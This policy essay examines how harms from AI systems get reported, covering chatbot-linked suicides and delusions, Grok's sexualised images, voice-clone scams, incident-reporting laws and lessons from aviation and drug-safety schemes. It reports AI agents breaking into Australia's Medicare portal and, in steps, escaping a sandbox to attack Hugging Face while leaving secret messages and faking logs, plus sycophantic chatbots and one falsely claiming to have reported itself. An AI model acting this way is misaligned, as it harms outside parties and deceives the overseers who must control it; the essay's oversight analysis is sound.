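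In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant and had validated whatever he said. About five weeks later OpenAI introduced parental controls. The company may already have been working on them, but no complaint from an ordinary user is known to have led to a comparable change so quickly.

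OpenAI responded that the family had quoted "selective portions of his chats that require more context", according to PolitiFact. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI went further and attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. This fits the first prediction only weakly, because defendants' lawyers routinely plead every available defence. The replies to Brooks are better evidence of how OpenAI treated complaints when it was not in court.

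An earlier case had tested whether such lawsuits could proceed. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of her claims go ahead. Conway accepted that the app could count as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. She did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death, and no jury will, because Garcia and the company agreed to settle in January 2026.

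Other plaintiffs have followed. Milton reports in *Man vs. Machine* (2026) that Brooks is suing OpenAI over his delusions and the damage to his reputation. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman (*Complaint*, 2026). The state is a much harder opponent than Brooks because it can afford a long case and does not have to prove that a plaintiff was mentally well before using ChatGPT.

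### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the results publicly, and some of the pictures showed children. When reporters asked xAI for comment, they got an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies". On 3 January 2026, Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. His warning blamed the users who requested the pictures and did not mention Grok's role in producing them.

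X restricted image generation on its platform to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes.

Regulators responded much faster than they had to earlier intimate images. India's technology ministry demanded changes on 2 January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok between those two dates. California's attorney general and the European Commission had opened investigations by the end of the month.

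This is the strongest evidence against the second prediction, since the harm was to people's dignity. But by 2026 many countries had laws against sharing such images, and Britain had a regulator with power over platforms. Years of campaigning had established the women in the pictures as legal claimants. The evidence was also public, so the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, could sample Grok's posts and estimate that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Nobody outside OpenAI could have made a similar estimate for delusional conversations.

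The response looks slower when measured from May 2025, when journalists reported that Grok would undress women in photographs on request. That report led to no comparable action. Opening an investigation also does not by itself help a woman whose picture is still online.

### Cloned voices

In January 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, answered a call and heard what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter sobbing. A man then demanded a ransom, saying he had kidnapped the girl. The daughter was safe, and DeStefano paid nothing. That June, she told a Senate subcommittee that when she tried to pursue the matter, police said they could do little because they considered it a prank call.

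She also said that another mother had phoned an emergency operator during the call, and that the operator already knew of scams that used AI to copy voices. So one part of the emergency services knew about the harm while the police treated it as a joke. Workload could explain the police response at least as well as disbelief. Such callers are hard to trace and often abroad, so an officer who opens a case is unlikely to close it.

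A year later, somebody copied the voice of a more powerful person, President Joe Biden. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls in which the imitation told them not to vote. The state's attorney general announced an investigation the next day. Within three weeks the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing law on automated calls covered AI-generated voices, and it later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million.

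The two cases differ in ways unrelated to status. Thousands of people received the Biden call, some had it on voicemail, and interfering with an election is a serious offence. A live call leaves no copy of the voice unless the victim records it, and nobody proved that the voice DeStefano heard was artificial. The lack of recordings also makes cloned voices hard to count. Fraud statistics usually sort cases by the caller's story, such as a relative in trouble, so a cloned voice and a good human impression can fall into the same category.

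### The Medicare breach

In the Medicare case, OpenAI reported the harm to a government. OpenAI had asked an experimental AI agent, which lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products, to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. On 19 June 2026, after failing to find the answer elsewhere, the agent got into non-public parts of a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

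Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what happened next, using e-mails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails an address for cybersecurity tips from the public | 83 |
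| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, see the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness is real | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard of it | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach only because it had begun reviewing old activity after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. That explains much of the first 54 days, but not why the company then took another 29 days to send an e-mail or why it used an inbox meant for the public.

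Services Australia handled the report fairly well. Once its staff noticed the message, they logged it, tested whether it was true and started repairs before they had finished checking. As far as anyone knows, the 1999 police desk did none of this for the nine-year-old girl's parents. But the staff took almost 36 hours to notice the message, which was too long for a report that an outside company's AI had read internal files on a government server. The agency also took too long to tell the rest of the government.

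Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 23 September. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials' anger at the delay. OpenAI apologised five days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), admitting that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026). Brooks had written to OpenAI repeatedly about a harm to his own mind and received advice about settings.

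However, at least one report has been received better than most people reporting a new technological harm in the 1990s could have hoped. OpenAI disclosed a breach that Australian officials had apparently not noticed. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) quotes Albanese's view that the company had been constructive and open since the news came out. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

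### How the predictions fared

Dates for the first report, reply and remedy show how unevenly institutions responded.

| Case | First report | First reply | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot delusions | March 2025, among the complaints Gizmodo published | No individual reply from the FTC; generic advice from OpenAI to Brooks | October 2025, when OpenAI announced an updated model |
| Grok images | May 2025 in the press; late December 2025 on a large scale | "Legacy Media Lies", by early January 2026 | 9 January 2026 |
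| DeStefano's ransom call | January 2023 | Police called it a prank | None known |
| Biden's cloned voice | January 2024 | The next day | February 2024 |
| Medicare breach | 10 September 2026 | Checks began on 11 September | Repairs under way by 14 September |

The first prediction holds for Brooks and, less clearly, for the Raines. It fails for the Medicare breach. It also fails for the women in Grok's pictures, because Musk blamed the people who had asked for the images. Chatbot users who are harmed may be especially easy to blame because they wrote half of the conversation.

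OpenAI's treatment of copyright supports the second prediction. Its video app Sora, launched on 30 September 2025, at first let users generate copyrighted characters unless the owners had opted out. Three days later Altman promised the owners more control. Changing a rule about copyrighted characters is easier than training a model to recognise mania, so the difference in speed is not due only to the threat of lawsuits. The Grok case also shows that a harm to dignity can get a quick response once the law recognises it.

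The evidence on the third prediction depends on who classified the report. The OECD's monitor classified Brooks's case correctly from news reports, but the company's own support desk did not.

The fourth prediction holds up best, even allowing for its unfair advantage. OpenAI's parental controls followed a lawsuit, X's restrictions followed an international scandal, and the review that uncovered the Medicare breach followed the Hugging Face break-in. One exception came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update within days after users complained that it made ChatGPT absurdly flattering. The users didn't need a lawsuit or statistics, but they did complain in public about something that annoyed a great many customers at once.

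### Who holds the evidence

Someone harmed by a chatbot can often save the conversation, just as a stalking victim in 1999 could print out the e-mails, but may not think to. One complaint in the FTC's database came from a parent who had been talking to ChatGPT after a son's funeral when it produced something so disturbing that the parent deleted every conversation, leaving only screenshots. The mother in Utah was in a harder position because the conversations were her son's.

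The conversation is also only part of the evidence. Adler found that OpenAI had tools that could detect that ChatGPT was agreeing with Brooks far too much, but that nobody had connected them to a process for intervening. Brooks could show what ChatGPT had written to him, but without someone like Adler he could not have shown that the company had the means to notice. He also could not see how many other customers were having similar conversations, just as the subpostmasters could not find out how many others were having similar problems with Horizon.

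Companies have some good reasons to keep chat records private. OpenAI gave the court Adam Raine's full transcripts under seal, and few families would want a dead child's conversations published online. But because the transcripts are sealed, the public has only the family's excerpts and OpenAI's assurance that the rest would change how people understand them. A company may also hold evidence of a danger that nobody has complained about, as OpenAI did when it flagged the account of a user who later carried out a school shooting.

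The Australian government had the same problem in a milder form. In an e-mail of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials (passwords or keys). *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the later public statement that the agent did retrieve credentials. OpenAI may have learned more in between. Services Australia could examine its own server, but anyone else had to rely on the latest account.

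Outsiders tried to work out what an OpenAI agent had done on the Australian Medicare portal. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the portal and found that its own code sent visitors to a guest entrance that needed no password, so the agent might only have followed the site's directions. Three days later, a fuller statement from OpenAI said that the agent had run commands and written files on the server, which makes that explanation less likely. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found public records of agents trying standard hacking techniques on other websites, and linked the activity to OpenAI. The dispute over the Medicare portal could be settled only with the agent's logs, which neither OpenAI nor the government had released when Martin wrote.

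Even people who know these systems well depend on the company to verify a chatbot's claims about itself. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, but ChatGPT's claim to have reported itself was so convincing that he had to ask his former employer whether it was true.

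## What current AI incident rules require and leave out

A law can require an AI company to tell the government what it finds in its logs, so that the government doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit or a leak. By December 2026 the European Union and a few American states had passed such laws, and the White House was designing its own process. Nearly all the duties fall on companies that develop AI, and the duties cover far fewer harms than people have reported.

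### Who must report, and how quickly

| Rule | Who must report, and to whom | What they must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national regulators | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days for infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | In force on paper since August 2026, but probably without effect until December 2027 |
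| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents, as above | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
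| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to a new state office | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours | Starts in 2027 |
| White House process | AI developers, to federal officials | Incidents involving advanced models | "Immediately" | Under design; the published guidance is voluntary |

Article 73 is the most detailed of these rules. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The deadlines run from the day the provider, usually the company that developed the system, learns of the incident. A provider that does not yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that might obscure the cause. The regulator has seven days to take appropriate measures.

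A hospital or employer that uses the system may learn of an incident before the provider does. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance requires that organisation to report the incident itself if the provider does not answer within 24 hours. The Act required the Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published the draft on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), and no final version appears to have followed.

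"High-risk" systems include those used in hiring, education, credit decisions and policing, as well as AI built into products such as medical devices and toys. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the duties on these systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected.

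Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026 with most of the Act. The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But the delayed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, a company can argue that it has no high-risk system and therefore nothing to report. When EU negotiators agreed on the delay, the law firm Pinsent Masons counted incident reporting among the postponed duties. Reporting will probably be postponed in practice, although no court seems to have ruled on the question.

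The EU did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, as the National Law Review points out. Article 55 covers the most capable of these models, such as those behind the leading chatbots, because their failures could affect society widely. Their developers have had to report serious incidents since August 2025 and have risked fines under the Act since August 2026. For now, OpenAI must report serious incidents in Europe, but a company that sells biased hiring software probably doesn't have to.

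The American state laws apply only to developers of frontier models, the most expensive and powerful ones. New York first planned to define incidents by very large harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its final law uses California's definition instead. Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced the 72-hour deadline when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Illinois has a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on how California should carry out its law.

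The federal process is newer and less settled. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how it began. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a disclosure process.

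The day after Michael's appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. These define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies also ask for reports of near misses. Congress has passed no law making any of this mandatory, and Michael's process does not appear to have produced a binding rule by early December.

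California could give federal guidance some legal force. SB 53 lets the state accept a federal standard in place of its own reporting rules if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard would break California law by failing to meet it.

All of these deadlines start only when the company knows about the incident, so they don't limit how long an incident can go unnoticed. In the Medicare case, a 15-day rule would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August 2026, two weeks before it did, but would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach. Similarly, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July, and the company did not notice until late September.

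### What an affected person can do

Article 73 has no procedure for people harmed by an AI system. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national regulator, which must take complaints into account in its work. But the complaint has to be that somebody broke the Act, and many of the duties a company might break don't apply until December 2027. The seven-day limit for regulators applies only to reports from companies.

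California lets the public, including affected people, report incidents through the same confidential portal that developers use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires a report to include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. A member of the public would need to know the law to give those reasons, and what happened inside the company to say whether internal use was involved.

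Under the statute, the Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so it can lawfully dismiss an affected person's report without reading it. The reporting section does not require the office to reply or the developer to notify the person harmed.

Starting in January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised totals. These totals will exclude any incidents the office has not reviewed. Individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. According to CalMatters (2025), the yearly report will not identify the models involved.

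Most complaints about chatbots would fail anyway, because they don't fit the definition. Allan Brooks's delusions were not a death or a bodily injury. Adam Raine died, but his parents would have had to argue that ChatGPT's replies to him amounted to a loss of control over the model, which is a very broad reading of the phrase.

European law is more promising for such cases because it counts serious harm to a person's health as a serious incident. A complaint to the company could even start the time limit for reporting by making the company aware of the harm. But this works only if support staff recognise the complaint as a report of such harm, which OpenAI's did not in Brooks's case. The company also makes the first judgement about whether its product caused the harm.

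The public might not hear about a European report either. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under Articles 73 and 55 go to different authorities and nobody is required to combine or publish them. They also found no public disclosure requirement in the New York law.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet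 access. They then entered Hugging Face's systems, partly with stolen credentials.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced the breach on 16 July, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. If Hugging Face had used California's portal that day, it could have described an attack by AI agents but not said whose they were.

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The break-in fell outside the law's four categories of reportable incidents.

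| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and this causes death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk: over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Nothing close to this |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
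| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Legislators chose this high threshold. A California Assembly analysis shows that they amended the bill to limit some categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

The fourth category is the only one that could have applied. KQED reports that SB 53 excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the wording that Sidhu and colleagues quote excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's test was designed to make models hack. Mission Local reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. If that counts as deceiving OpenAI, the category applies only if the deception also materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Reasonable people could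 disagree about whether it did, and under SB 53 the developer decides first.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Because the reporting threshold is so high, an office that receives no reports cannot tell whether companies are obeying the law.

OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026. European law did not clearly require this, since the EU's definition also depends on actual harm. The notification did not automatically lead to an outside investigation, because the EU rules do not require one. They also don't require developers to share what they learn with other companies.

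The outside investigation was voluntary, and OpenAI set its limits. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to study how well its safeguards had worked or how it had investigated and fixed the problem. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the secret message board and 700 had joined the attack, but they could not say whether OpenAI should have stopped it weeks earlier.

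The federal practices have the broadest definition of an incident, but companies don't have to follow them. They would probably have covered the break-in, because agents that escape a sandbox have plainly compromised their operator's controls.

### Proposals for wider duties

GovAI, a think tank, makes seven recommendations, several of which apply directly to the break-in. It recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Either change could have brought the case within California's law. It also recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, so that the company could no longer decide what investigators may look at. Finally, it calls for better ways of tracing an agent to its operator, which would have let Hugging Face find out who had attacked it.

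The brief also recommends rules on what data developers must preserve, and trials of a "safe harbour" (some legal protection for companies that report early and candidly). Developers would have to plan how to fix failures, and someone would check that they did so and share the lessons across the industry. These are sensible remedies for a developer that keeps quiet, but none of the seven proposals gives an affected person a right to an answer, and none would have helped Brooks.

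In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York's RAISE Act covers the wrong set of companies. The act identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them, but smaller models can now be dangerous too. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang would instead look at how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls.

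They also point out that when a company releases a model for anyone to download, it can no longer see what happens to the model. A reporting duty on the developer alone would miss incidents the developer can't see, so they want duties all along the supply chain, including for businesses that put models to use. The rules would then cover the hospitals, employers and app makers that affected people deal with, but also many small firms with no staff to write reports. Matias and Zhang suggest infrastructure to make reporting cheaper, and common standards, which don't exist yet.

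On 18 November 2026, California released recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing and let officials order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). Governor Gavin Newsom is about to leave office, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). OpenAI has also asked the state to toughen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

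### The argument over narrow duties

Supporters of narrow duties worry about cost. The findings in ETO AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) include the aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the EU gave a similar reason for its postponement. The concern is fair, but a company's size is a poor guide to the harm its product can do. When Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, he warned that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

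A broad duty could also produce more reports than regulators can handle. Sidhu and colleagues describe this problem inside companies, where staff must already check large numbers of automated alerts, and it could be worse for a regulator. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that there were 4 million bad chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2025, which is about 11,000 a day. If each one produced a report that took ten minutes to read, the regulator would need nearly 230 people reading for eight hours a day, every day of the year.

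Instead of filing 4 million separate reports, though, a company could send a regular total and explain how it counted. Frontier developers already send California summaries of their internal risk assessments about every three months. The incidents GovAI has in mind are also unlikely to produce that many reports. The governor's office referred to "dozens" of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Even if companies have hidden ten times as many, a small office could read every report.

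The Office of Emergency Services defended the threshold by telling Mission Local that legislators never meant SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. That defence is reasonable for a stolen laptop or a phishing e-mail, but weaker for an incident in which the company's own models carried out the attack.

Confidentiality is a better reason to limit publication than to limit reporting. A detailed account of an unrepaired flaw could help the next attacker, and companies have real trade secrets. But a developer can tell a regulator in private, and the regulator can publish the lesson once the developer has fixed the flaw. If everything stays secret, other developers may make the same mistake. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic and Meta found and published similar incidents of their own.

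The fear of lawsuits and prosecution is harder to address. Hoefer observes that a candid report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor needs. California's attorney general opened an investigation after OpenAI went public. Matias and Zhang believe the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and a company that expects to be punished for reporting honestly may well investigate less.

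GovAI's safe harbour could reduce that fear, but its scope matters. The law could bar plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but still let courts see the logs and e-mails behind it. If it also protected the logs, people harmed by an AI system would be no better placed than the subpostmasters were.

A regulator can also require reports of a narrow set of incidents and invite voluntary reports of a wider set. Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and discuss voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds. California already encourages, but cannot require, developers to report incidents with less advanced models. OpenAI's notice to the EU suggests that some companies will report more than the law clearly requires, at least after a victim has made the incident public.

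The high threshold also undermines SB 53's purpose. *Trust but Verify* describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before deciding on stricter rules. If 700 agents can attack another company without triggering a report, the state will gather little of it. California's legislators could then end up waiting for evidence that the law does not require companies to report, a problem similar to the one with the internet providers' argument in 1999.

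## How to design a reporting channel for AI harm

California might have learned about the Hugging Face break-in if companies had been under stricter duties, but Allan Brooks needed somewhere to send his own report. The earlier cases show how true reports got lost, which suggests what such a channel should include. The table pairs each failure with a feature meant to prevent it.

| What went wrong | Feature | Main cost |
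|---|---|---|
| Benefits officials had no category for Carmita Wood's reason for leaving her job | People describe the harm in their own words, and staff add categories later | Somebody has to read and sort the text |
| The Post Office judged complaints about its own software | An operator independent of the developer receives the report | The operator needs funding and knows less about the system |
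| Dawn heard nothing while police looked for her harasser | A receipt number, a deadline for a reply and a stated reason for closing the case | Staff may close cases hastily to meet the deadline |
| Subpostmasters could not see Horizon's error logs | The developer must keep the relevant logs once somebody reports | Private conversations stay in storage for longer |
| Discord moderators banned a woman who had reported a man for soliciting her as a minor | Confidentiality, and a ban on retaliation | The company may find it harder to answer the complaint |
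| Federal agents told Holly Jacobs that her case was not a matter of national security | One entry point, whose staff forward the report to the right agency | A central office can become a bottleneck |
| Helpline staff told subpostmasters that nobody else had the problem | Published counts of reports | Readers may mistake the counts for rates of harm |

The evidence for these features is uneven. Aviation and medicine have decades of experience with confidentiality, outside operators and open intake. Nobody seems to have measured whether a receipt or a deadline makes people more willing to report AI harm.

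### How the aviation system got pilots to report

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning other airlines.

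The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975, and it failed. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes a light flow of reports, while the pilots' association AOPA says there were none in the first six months. Pilots distrusted the FAA because it could punish them for what they admitted, and the airline pilots' union said someone other than the FAA had to receive the reports. The FAA then arranged for the space agency NASA, which had no power over pilots, to run a replacement, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It opened in April 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold.

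NASA's staff first checked the reports for crimes and accidents, which they passed to the authorities with the reporter's name. An analyst read each remaining report, telephoned the reporter if anything was unclear, and then removed every identifying detail. The name was on a detachable strip, which staff sent back as proof of filing. In 1979 analysts needed to call about 16% of reporters and reached roughly 70% of those, so they could clarify about one report in nine by phone, which would have been impossible in a fully anonymous system.

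Pilots also got limited immunity. If somebody reported an incident in time, the FAA agreed not to discipline anyone involved, except in cases of crime, accidents or recklessness. Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, tried to abolish this protection in 1979. He said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had blocked another 116. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

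Representative John Burton, who chaired the subcommittee overseeing the FAA, replied that more than a quarter of the lost cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed. After talks with the aviation groups, Bond settled for a narrower rule. Only the person who filed a report would be safe from a penalty, and only if the FAA had not caught that person in an earlier violation. The FAA could still investigate and record the violation.

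Pilots had good reason to fear the change, because an FAA scheme for reporting near misses had collapsed after the agency withdrew immunity around 1970. But ASRS survived, and NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, so partial immunity was evidently enough. The tenfold rise in 1976 is better evidence that an outside operator encourages reporting than that immunity does, since the FAA's failed programme also seems to have offered a waiver. Pilots' organisations began recommending the system to their members at about the same time, though, and nobody can separate the effect of their support from that of the outside operator.

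The same design did much worse on the railways. The Federal Railroad Administration copied it, with NASA as the operator, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 American railway companies took part. They suspect AI developers could be as hard to recruit, because these firms compete fiercely and their staff have almost no unions.

A few reports can be enough to reveal a danger. One dark night, air traffic control cleared a pilot near Las Vegas to descend to 3,500 feet. He had to ask at least three times before anyone told him that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. According to Eisenbraun, the pilot's report was the second of its kind, and NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures.

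But NASA can only pass warnings on. For years, pilots told ASRS about helicopters flying within hundreds of feet of airliners at Reagan National Airport in Washington, according to Good Morning America. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided there, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that the causes included the FAA's failure to review available data and act on recommendations (NTSB). An AI channel therefore also needs an official who must respond to its warnings, preferably in public.

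Pilots who write to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) are often describing their own mistakes, and they want protection more than a reply. Employees of AI companies are in a similar position. But someone harmed by a chatbot usually wants an investigation and a reply, so staff cannot detach the person's name from the report and mail it back to them, as ASRS does.

### What patients added to the Yellow Card scheme

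Britain's Yellow Card scheme collects reports of suspected side effects from medicines. It began in 1964, after thalidomide, a drug that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. For four decades only health professionals could report. A patient first had to persuade a doctor that the drug might be to blame, so the doctor, like an officer at a police desk, could decide whether a report was made. The scheme opened to patients nationally in 2005.

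*Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions to the UK 'Yellow Card Scheme'* (Avery et al., 2011) compared about 5,200 reports from patients with 21,000 from health professionals over two years. The share of serious reports was similar in both groups. Patients described their reactions in more detail and more often explained how the reactions had affected their lives. Adding the patient reports brought out 47 suspected serious reactions that the official product information did not mention, which the regulator would still have to check.

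Combining the two sets of reports also hid some possible warnings, though fewer than it revealed. The reason lies in how regulators search for them. A common method is to compare how often a reaction appears in reports about one drug and in reports about all the others:

ratio = share of this drug's reports that mention the reaction ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it

Analysts should examine reports from each group, such as professionals and patients, separately as well as together, because combining them can hide a warning. Suppose that 10 of 200 professional reports on a drug mention fainting, compared with 1% of reports on other drugs. The ratio is 5, well above 2, a common threshold for a closer look. Patients then send 400 reports about the same drug, mostly about nausea, and only one mentions fainting. Fainting now appears in 11 of 600 reports, and the ratio falls below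 the threshold to about 1.8, even though the drug is no safer.

This method would suit chatbots because it doesn't require knowing how many people use each one. If delusions made up a much larger share of the reports about one model than about its rivals, an investigator would have a reason to look into that model. The ratio would not show how common the delusions were, and a wave of news stories about one company could distort it.

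Patients can report harm only if they know where to report it. In 2009, four years after the Yellow Card scheme opened to patients, Avery and colleagues found that only 8.5% of the public had heard of it. Opening the scheme also didn't make the health service listen. In 2020, 15 years after patients could first send in Yellow Cards, a government-commissioned review led by Baroness Cumberlege examined patients' complaints about two drugs and about pelvic mesh implants. Its report, *First Do No Harm*, called the healthcare system "disjointed, siloed, unresponsive and defensive" and recommended substantial changes to how the medicines regulator handled reports of harm.

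### Who should report, and to whom

Wei and Heim divide designing a reporting system into seven choices: its purpose, who sends and receives reports, which type of incident it covers, whether near misses count, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's name, and what happens afterwards. The purpose affects most of the other choices. A system that holds companies to account needs the power to fine them, but fines discourage the candour that a system for learning from incidents depends on. Wei and Heim found few systems that serve both purposes, and suggest that AI may need separate ones.

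A reporting system for AI harm could have one channel for people inside AI companies, modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and another for affected people, whose reports would go to a regulator. Wei and Heim cite evidence that products become safer when the public can report to regulators, especially if the regulator can act on what it learns. But a regulator may avoid asking for reports that could make it look negligent. An independent office could receive and count the public's reports before passing them on, which would make it harder for the regulator to lose them.

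An AI developer is a poor choice to run the reporting channel, even if it means well. NASA's paper *ASRS* warns that fear of liability can distort a company's internal investigations and tempt it to suppress embarrassing findings. Whatever the company learns may also stay there, as United's warning about the mountain did. An outside operator can have conflicts of interest too, for example if AI companies pay for it, and Matias and Zhang call for strong standards for documenting and minimising them. The FAA pays for ASRS, so an operator can take money from an interested party if everyone knows about the arrangement and trusts the people who run it.

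Affected people know only part of what goes wrong. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), therefore recommends combining three kinds of reporting. Companies would have to report certain incidents, companies and professionals could voluntarily report others, and any member of the public could also submit reports.

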